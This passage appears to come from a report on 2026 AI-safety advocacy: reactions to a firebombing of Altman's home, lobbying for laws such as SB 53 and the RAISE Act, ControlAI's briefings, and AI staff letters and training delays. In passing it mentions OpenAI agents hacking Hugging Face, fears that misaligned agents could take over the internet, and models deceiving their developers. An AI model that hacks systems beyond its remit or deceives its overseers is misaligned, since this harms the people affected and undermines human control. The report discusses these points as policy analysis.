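Reporters connected the attack to campaign groups in their coverage. Goldman's article introduces PauseAI and Stop AI as groups "facing questions after the attack", and Duffy's headline calls the attack part of a dark side of the anti-AI movement. SFist's report on the suspect's first court appearance also mentions a peaceful demonstration by Stop the AI Race, which had no reported connection to him. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions began. She told Goldman that people were smearing her group.

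Most of these articles also included the groups' side. A Fortune article (2026) whose headline called the suspect an "AI doomer" quoted the Future of Life Institute's condemnation and PauseAI's account of his 34 messages. Careful readers would have learned that PauseAI was not involved, but people who saw only the headlines might not have. These are only a few examples, and a proper count would compare how often articles about PauseAI mentioned violence before and after April.

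Admirers of the attack can also create unwelcome links between it and campaign groups, which the groups can't prevent with press releases. Duffy found one person on X calling the attacker a hero and several calling the attack justified. In the comments on Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), one person wanted readers to help pay the suspect's legal bills and suggested that "the nonviolent type" give to Stop AI or PauseAI.

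In the Austrian experiment on distancing, a moderate climate group gained from another group's radical tactics only if it rejected them. This finding may not apply to PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, although they rejected the firebombing immediately and without qualification. The experiment concerned vandalism, and people may react very differently to an attack on someone's home while he is asleep.

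The experiment also described two separate groups, but in April PauseAI had no radical group to contrast itself with, only a suspect who had spent time on PauseAI's own server. The public also learns very little about a group when it rejects a firebombing, because nearly everyone, including OpenAI, condemned the attack on Altman's home. A climate group that criticises vandalism by fellow activists, by contrast, is taking a side in a real disagreement. The groups' statements probably limited the damage without winning them new support, but saying nothing would almost certainly have been worse.

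### Did support for regulation change?

The effect of the attack on public support for regulating AI is unknown. A week afterwards, Fortune (2026) cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, but a single poll cannot show whether opinion changed.

Polls taken further apart show no sign of a large and lasting shift. Americans were about as worried about AI in September as in February and March, according to Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac. But people could stay worried about AI while becoming warier of those campaigning against it.

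The Hugging Face hack and the warnings from Anthropic staff also came between the polls, and either could have offset a fall in support. The polls would also have missed a short backlash. The backlash after Animal Rising's protest at the Grand National had largely faded within six months, and the September polls came five months after the firebombing. Social Change Lab could time a survey to start just before the M25 blockade, but nobody can do that for an attack, so a useful measurement would have to come from a poll that was already asking the same questions every week.

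There is a little more evidence on recruitment. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups rose after the Hugging Face hack in July and jumped again in the autumn. The link to the suspect didn't stop large numbers of people from joining, although more might have joined without it.

### Did any legislator or company change position?

The immediate reactions included no clear change of policy. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to operate more predictably, but this did not commit the company to anything specific. Lehane wanted the company to explain AI's benefits better, which would change its message at most. OpenAI's partial pause later in the year followed the Hugging Face hack, so it would be a mistake to credit the firebombing with it.

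Officials could also use an attack as a pretext to restrict lawful groups, as British ministers used Just Stop Oil's blockades to justify tougher protest laws. Krishnan quickly blamed campaigners in a post on X, but the post did not restrict what they could do. The federal prosecutor in San Francisco said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. That threat was aimed at the defendant, not PauseAI. It is unknown whether any member of Congress became less willing to meet Elmore, and a cancelled or unreturned call would be hard to detect from outside.

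The sociologist Doug McAdam was more optimistic about the movement's prospects. He told Duffy that radical outbursts can make moderates more credible, and that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. He is surely right about visibility, but he was speaking within days of the attack, too early for anyone to have measured leverage. Most of the research on violent fringes suggests that they either don't help a movement or harm it.

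## Lobbying and expert advice to governments

Governments adopted several AI safety measures before the larger marches of 2026. Think tanks, researchers and lobbyists helped shape many of these measures through insider advocacy. In some cases the public record shows what they asked for and how much of it the final measures included.

### Early gains in Washington, London and Brussels

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training unusually powerful models and to share their safety test results. In December, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank, had helped draft the order. RAND's chief executive had worked in Biden's White House, and RAND had received large grants from Coefficient Giving, then known as Open Philanthropy. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, advocates only had to persuade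 one administration, but the next could revoke it just as easily. President Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Insider advocates in Britain helped create a more durable institution. In 2023 the technology investor Matt Clifford helped Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up an AI taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. Clifford had said that AI could "kill many humans" within two years, according to Boyd-Wallis's *We can’t base artificial intelligence laws off of the risks*, which criticised politicians for acting on assumed dangers. The two years passed without such a disaster, but the institute survived a change of governing party and a later change of prime minister. Its budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American equivalent gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*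 (2026).

Late in 2026, the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. Burnham then told MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted a commentator who thought it had taken both the letter and the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to make him care. His warning about self-improving AI more likely came from the institute and from the AI company leaders he had just spoken to, since a cyberattack is little evidence of that risk.

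This access has not yet produced a law. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. More than a year later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that there was still no bill. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans for stronger protections. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers.

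The EU passed the AI Act, and Transformer credits AI safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with its red-teaming and transparency requirements. But it calls such gains fragile because the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act. The delay is a limited setback for these advocates, because the European Commission's November 2025 proposal mainly postponed rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. It did not postpone the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which had begun to apply that August.

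### California's two attempts

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode were among the sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered models based on their cost and size, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

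Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener drew on their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. SB 53 requires companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement and audits. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that AI developers obtained significant changes to SB 53 before it passed.

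### What compromise bought in New York

The changes to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are easier to trace, because the state published each version. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Mondaq's *New York advances frontier AI bill* (2025) interprets it as their attempt to answer specific criticisms of SB 1047, so its first version probably already contained some concessions.

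The table compares the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as Gounardes introduced it (New York State Senate, 2025), the amended version the legislature passed in June (New York State Senate, 2025), and the version that replaced it (New York State Legislature).

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban, but companies must follow their own published safety plans |
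| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Main test for which companies the law covers | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 5% of training costs | $10 million | $1 million |
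| Dedicated state office | No | No | Yes |

A company that had spent $1 billion on computing to train its models could have faced a first fine of $50 million under the March 2025 text, but only $1 million under the final one. The revenue test also leaves out developers that have attracted large investments but sell very little.

The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The June text would have required a company to report a model that acted on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of disaster. The final text counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack under the June text, but might not have had to under the final text unless its agents had used deception to get around the company's own controls.

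Governor Kathy Hochul was responsible for most of the late changes. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), her draft crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53. She wrote in a memorandum that the original bill placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That is a reasonable complaint about a ban on "unreasonable risk", a phrase that companies and courts could have disputed for years, but a weaker reason to cut the fines by 90%.

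The sponsors won some things back. Hochul's draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as SB 53 does, but legislators restored the 72-hour deadline. They also obtained the new office, which can write further rules. The final law lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and requires companies to send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This requirement covers systems that have not been released to the public, which neither earlier version clearly did.

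The sponsors compromised to get a law that takes effect in January 2027, along with an office that may strengthen it later. In exchange, they gave up the only provision that would have let the state stop a release. The result gave campaigners for transparency most of what they asked for and campaigners for a pause almost nothing.

SB 53 also shows how a modest success can hold back a more ambitious bill. Once California had a law that companies would accept, Hochul could use its text to replace New York's. Bores told City & State that some in the industry had been presenting SB 53 as the ceiling on AI safety rules. The final RAISE Act went further than SB 53, but its sponsors had to negotiate additions to California's version.

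### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI uses insider methods to pursue one of the largest demands in the field, a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It started briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory meetings up to February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person.

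ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to sign a statement. Staffers and MPs who saw an early draft predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 people had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by members of a group that works with ControlAI and shares some of its staff. About half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. About 10,000 emails from constituents led directly to only five to ten signatures. García Martínez nevertheless believes the emails made MPs more aware of the issue, and says recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters began introducing colleagues.

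The statement said that superintelligence would compromise national security, but it asked only for the binding regulation that the government had already promised, which was much milder than the ban ControlAI wanted. As parliamentarians learned more, ControlAI began to argue for a ban. By October 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged Burnham to support one (The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, 2026). That is fewer than the 93 who had signed the milder statement by May, and they were not necessarily the same people, but it is a lot of support for a demand that might have seemed strange two years earlier.

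In lgonza's comparison of nine British campaigns, ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest, but the ranking depends on whether one counts all signatories or only MPs. ControlAI took 16 months to recruit about 46 MPs, whereas the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in about a year. However, the People's Pledge had a famous issue and a sympathetic press, while ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament.

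ControlAI also had far less access to ministers than the industry. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and other supporters of the industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its AI division had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined. These numbers don't measure influence, since companies have many subjects to discuss with ministers. Access to ministers still matters, because backbenchers can't pass a law that ministers oppose.

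ControlAI advised on the drafting of an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs backed the amendment in March 2026, but the government rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October, though, Narayan said that the government would amend the same bill to address "loss-of-control" risks (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). ControlAI may have helped to put those risks on the agenda, but by then the Hugging Face hack had given ministers a separate reason to act.

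The other proposal was a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI had drafted it and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. ControlAI also advised on a similar bill in the US Congress. Getting a bill it wrote before Parliament is an achievement for a small group, even if the bill goes no further.

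ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, credits events with much of the political interest. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic woke up legislators around the world. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report on the two bills, emphasizes the Hugging Face hack. The briefings still mattered, because ControlAI had a draft ready and MPs willing to introduce it. ControlAI's role resembles that of moderates in the theory of radical flank effects, except that an accident rather than radicals created the crisis, and ControlAI was asking for a ban.

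The group's work abroad is harder to judge. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, and its efforts had led to parliamentary hearings in Canada (Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, 2026). ControlAI also says it has helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. These messages are outside pressure, so the group's results can't be credited to briefings alone. It refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because it thinks they do nothing to prevent extinction. This keeps its demand clear but loses it allies among the people who joined the marches of late 2026.

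### The federal turn of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it with the Biden rule that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. Unlike Trump's voluntary scheme, Biden's rule was compulsory, but it covered information about models rather than access to them.

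Advocates had been asking for pre-release testing for years, but security concerns seem to have driven the order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* traces it to Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Officials would assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and use the models to look for weaknesses in federal systems and critical infrastructure, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also describes an effort to speed up cybersecurity work.

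Trump had postponed an earlier draft only weeks before issuing the executive order on AI oversight and cybersecurity. Officials had considered a 90-day review period. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warned that companies might still find the voluntary framework hard to refuse.

Events soon supported that warning. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare later described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. No AI protest or lobbying campaign is known to have taken a frontier model off the market.

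Without evidence from inside the administration, the security explanation is the better one, because a model that can break into banks and government networks would worry security officials who had never met an AI safety lobbyist. AI safety advocates may still deserve some indirect credit. They had spent years explaining why governments should test models before release, and the British institute had shown that it could be done. Anthropic, which warned about Mythos, also has many employees who share the advocates' fears.

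Security officials also have different aims from the advocates. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, and by October the British institute had only recently resumed its tests. The block kept powerful models out of foreign hands, but it also disrupted one of the insiders' most durable achievements. The Jakarta Post argues that governments become more willing to restrict AI once they see it as a matter of national security. That seems right, but they may not choose the restrictions that safety advocates want, and a government that fears falling behind China may be especially reluctant to pause.

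### Does moderation protect a group from attack?

OpenAI's conduct in 2025 suggests that companies may not leave moderate groups alone just because they avoid disruption and ask for modest laws. While defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, the company sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News reported in October that at least seven had received one.

A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private communications about SB 53, a transparency bill that Encode supported. Encode's position was hardly extreme, since Anthropic had also endorsed the bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices it had spoken to about the company's plans to restructure.

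OpenAI replied that it was trying to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief in the case that supported part of Musk's argument, so the company had some reason to ask about a connection. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, so it is less clear why it required messages about a state safety bill. The head of OpenAI's mission alignment team said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great.

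A group that gives up disruptive tactics in the hope of being left alone may still be subpoenaed, and answering a broad subpoena can take weeks of legal work, a serious burden for an organisation with only a few staff. But the subpoenas don't show that moderation is useless. OpenAI may have targeted these groups because they were effective, or simply because they had intervened in its restructuring. Stop AI's members also faced arrest and jail, which is much worse than a demand for documents.

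ControlAI had a similar experience in the press. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative American site, presented the US superintelligence bill as the work of ControlAI, a London pressure group whose funder, Jaan Tallinn, had led an early investment in Anthropic. It repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted the bill, but also quoted Time magazine, which reported that the group had only consulted on it. ControlAI calls itself strictly nonpartisan, used quiet methods and had shared its own draft with both parties, but an opponent still linked it to the left once Senator Sanders had taken up the cause.

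### How much the insiders' gains are worth

Executive orders are easy to reverse, as critics say of insider advocacy's gains in general, but the state laws and most of the EU's rules on powerful models are still in place. The next president could revoke Biden's order on his own, and did, whereas a hostile New York governor would need the legislature to repeal the RAISE Act. The more durable gains also tend to be narrow, because legislators weakened them until the governor would sign.

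Another criticism is that cooperating with companies gives them unearned credibility, which is known as "safetywashing". Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety treat certain companies as "good guys" even though all the companies are in the same race. The RAISE Act offers some support for this worry. According to its preamble, the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily. Much of the law therefore requires what they were doing anyway, and they can tell the public that they are regulated.

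Still, turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty is useful. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any safety information, PauseAI could only embarrass the company. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a model, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. The law exempts access given mainly to evaluate a model, which may be a loophole, because a company could call a release "experimental", as Google did. PauseAI's demand for a clear definition of deployment addressed the same gap. A specialist advising legislators as they drafted the exemption could have closed the gap with one sentence.

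AI protest is not known to have produced a statute. Defenders of insider advocacy can also cite this, but it is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because insiders started earlier and had far more money. ControlAI's briefings have not produced a statute either. No one knows whether legislators would have voted for SB 53 or the RAISE Act if polls had shown public indifference to AI.

The Big Ask, one of the British campaigns that lgonza used for comparison, suggests how the methods might work together. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 to demand a binding climate law, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs signed a supportive motion. The Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch. ControlAI could not simply copy the campaign, because climate change was already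 a familiar problem and Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff. But ControlAI's lobbyists could tell an MP how many constituents had written, and 10,000 emails spread across Britain come to only about 15 per MP.

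## Open letters, resignations and pressure from AI company staff

Unlike lobbyists, employees of an AI company already work with the people who decide whether to train the next model. They can argue with managers in private, or pressure their employer publicly by signing open letters and resigning. In 2026 they did both on a larger scale than before, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some of their work, though it is unclear how much of the delay the staff caused.

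### Letters from 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. None of the leading companies stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous AI, and compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

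In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it. Britain's first AI summit and President Biden's executive order followed that autumn, but the statement had not called for either, and it did not commit its signatories to any action.

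In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter on the "right to warn". They asked companies to drop contracts that ban criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to release former staff from such contracts. California's SB 53 later protected some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter wasn't solely responsible for that protection, but its requests were narrow enough to write into a bill.

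The October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign this one. No government adopted a ban, although legislators in London and Washington proposed one in September 2026.

### The letter of July 2026

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter arguing that the companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and there was not yet any way to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international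 effort to develop one.

The 1,171 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later guessed that 8–10% of all frontier company employees had signed. That looks too high, since even the 1,386 signatures she counted would be only about 5% of the staff at those three companies. But senior people signed at a higher rate than others, so the percentages understate the letter's weight.

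People who thought AI was advancing at the right speed could still sign the letter if they thought governments should be able to slow it later, because the letter did not ask anyone to slow down. thezvi attributes much of its support to this distinction between slowing AI and being able to slow it, and to the use of "pacing" rather than "pause". The letter also avoided spelling out the danger of extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while saying he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Amodei could also sign, although in January he still considered slowing AI fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

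The same wording made the request easy to grant without slowing AI development, because it set no speed limit or deadline and specified no danger that would trigger a slowdown. The signatories also addressed the government, not their employers, so a company could endorse the letter and carry on as before. OpenAI endorsed it but placed the need for slower progress "at some point in the future". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, but he said so in a personal comment beside his signature.

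Many people nevertheless heard a stronger demand than the letter made. Gold reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that staff had urged the government to slow development. Wang herself described the letter that way. Campaigners for a slowdown gained from the confusion because more than 1,000 insiders appeared to agree with them. Executives also gained, because they could endorse a letter with a bold reputation while giving up very little. ControlAI had faced a similar trade-off with British politicians, more of whom signed its mild statement than later supported its proposed ban.

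### From Coxon's resignation to the executives' statements

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic said in a staff chat that he had only made public "what we've all been saying". The report was based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, six of whom said that AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Some employees spoke publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and Julie Steele, who did similar work at OpenAI,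 said companies needed to slow down.

Two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. This could be useful because a letter gives staff no way to respond when an employer ignores it. But the coalition has not yet publicly claimed to have changed any company's policy.

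Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Then, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay, arguing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face hack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

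The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety work from within.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that everyone complies.

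Anthropic committed only to the first, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), and Hassabis also supported him. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed slower development. That was a striking change in what they said, but the headline's claim that they had hit the brakes was premature.

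The second step is difficult because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that American courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Executives therefore had a legitimate reason to ask for government help, as the July letter had done. The legal risk did not justify waiting, however, because a company can slow down on its own without an agreement.

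On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under it, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check their safety measures, and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word text has no deadlines or penalties and falls short of what the signatories had been demanding in public. This weakens the claim that only the government's reluctance was holding them back, though Trump had rejected a slowdown and may have been unwilling to sign anything stronger.

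Both companies made further statements on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with compulsory testing and a limit on how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, and said society could relax these limits as safety improves. Development would continue under both proposals, so neither is a pause, though OpenAI's would require companies to stop at each limit until they could show adequate safeguards.

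### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, research leaders added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The leaders did not say what the breach was.

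The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to examine the hack. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

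In a joint letter, the three denied leaking information to the press about OpenAI's new, harder-to-monitor designs. They said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports that they described one possible breach, in which Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it.

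Outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI chose to publicly accuse the three of a serious breach without giving the details needed to judge the accusation. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone investigating a hack with an outside body could easily share something that a strict reading of company policy forbids. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would be useful whichever account is correct.

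OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. It promised to keep its models easy to monitor and to go ahead with outside evaluators. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. A better test is whether other employees still feel able to speak to evaluators. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. A colleague who remembers that post and doesn't know why Korbak lost his job will probably be more careful.

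### How much the companies slowed down

OpenAI was the first to delay its work. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for doing tasks well) for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had slowed down on its own more than three weeks before Anthropic's September promise, which Puel calls the first unilateral commitment by an AI company. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost".

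Amodei disclosed in his November essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January because it wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

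| Company and date | What it delayed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Smaller experiments and product releases |
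| Anthropic, announced November 2026 | Use of new frontier models in capabilities research, for 14 days each | Safety and security research |

Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have announced similar delays. Meta seems to have sped up instead, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

These delays seem to slow AI progress only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is low because other research continues while the training run waits, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimated effect of the 14-day rule was larger. If Anthropic kept following it as AI took over more of the research, the rule would delay the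 full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Lifland's group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, so it has some reason to find these measures inadequate, and such forecasts are very uncertain. But even if the estimate were ten times higher, the delay would be less than a month. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks can erase much of one company's lead without greatly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

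Outsiders also have trouble checking that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. The best evidence of a real delay is that Anthropic told investors in October, in a document filed before selling shares, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. For this reason Tech Trenches, though scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic moved something.

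Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If the staff stay in their new jobs after January, the transfer may matter more than the delay.

### Why the executives changed their position

Pressure from staff, the Hugging Face hack and commercial interest could each explain why executives began to call for slower progress. These causes could also have combined, since the hack was part of what alarmed the staff.

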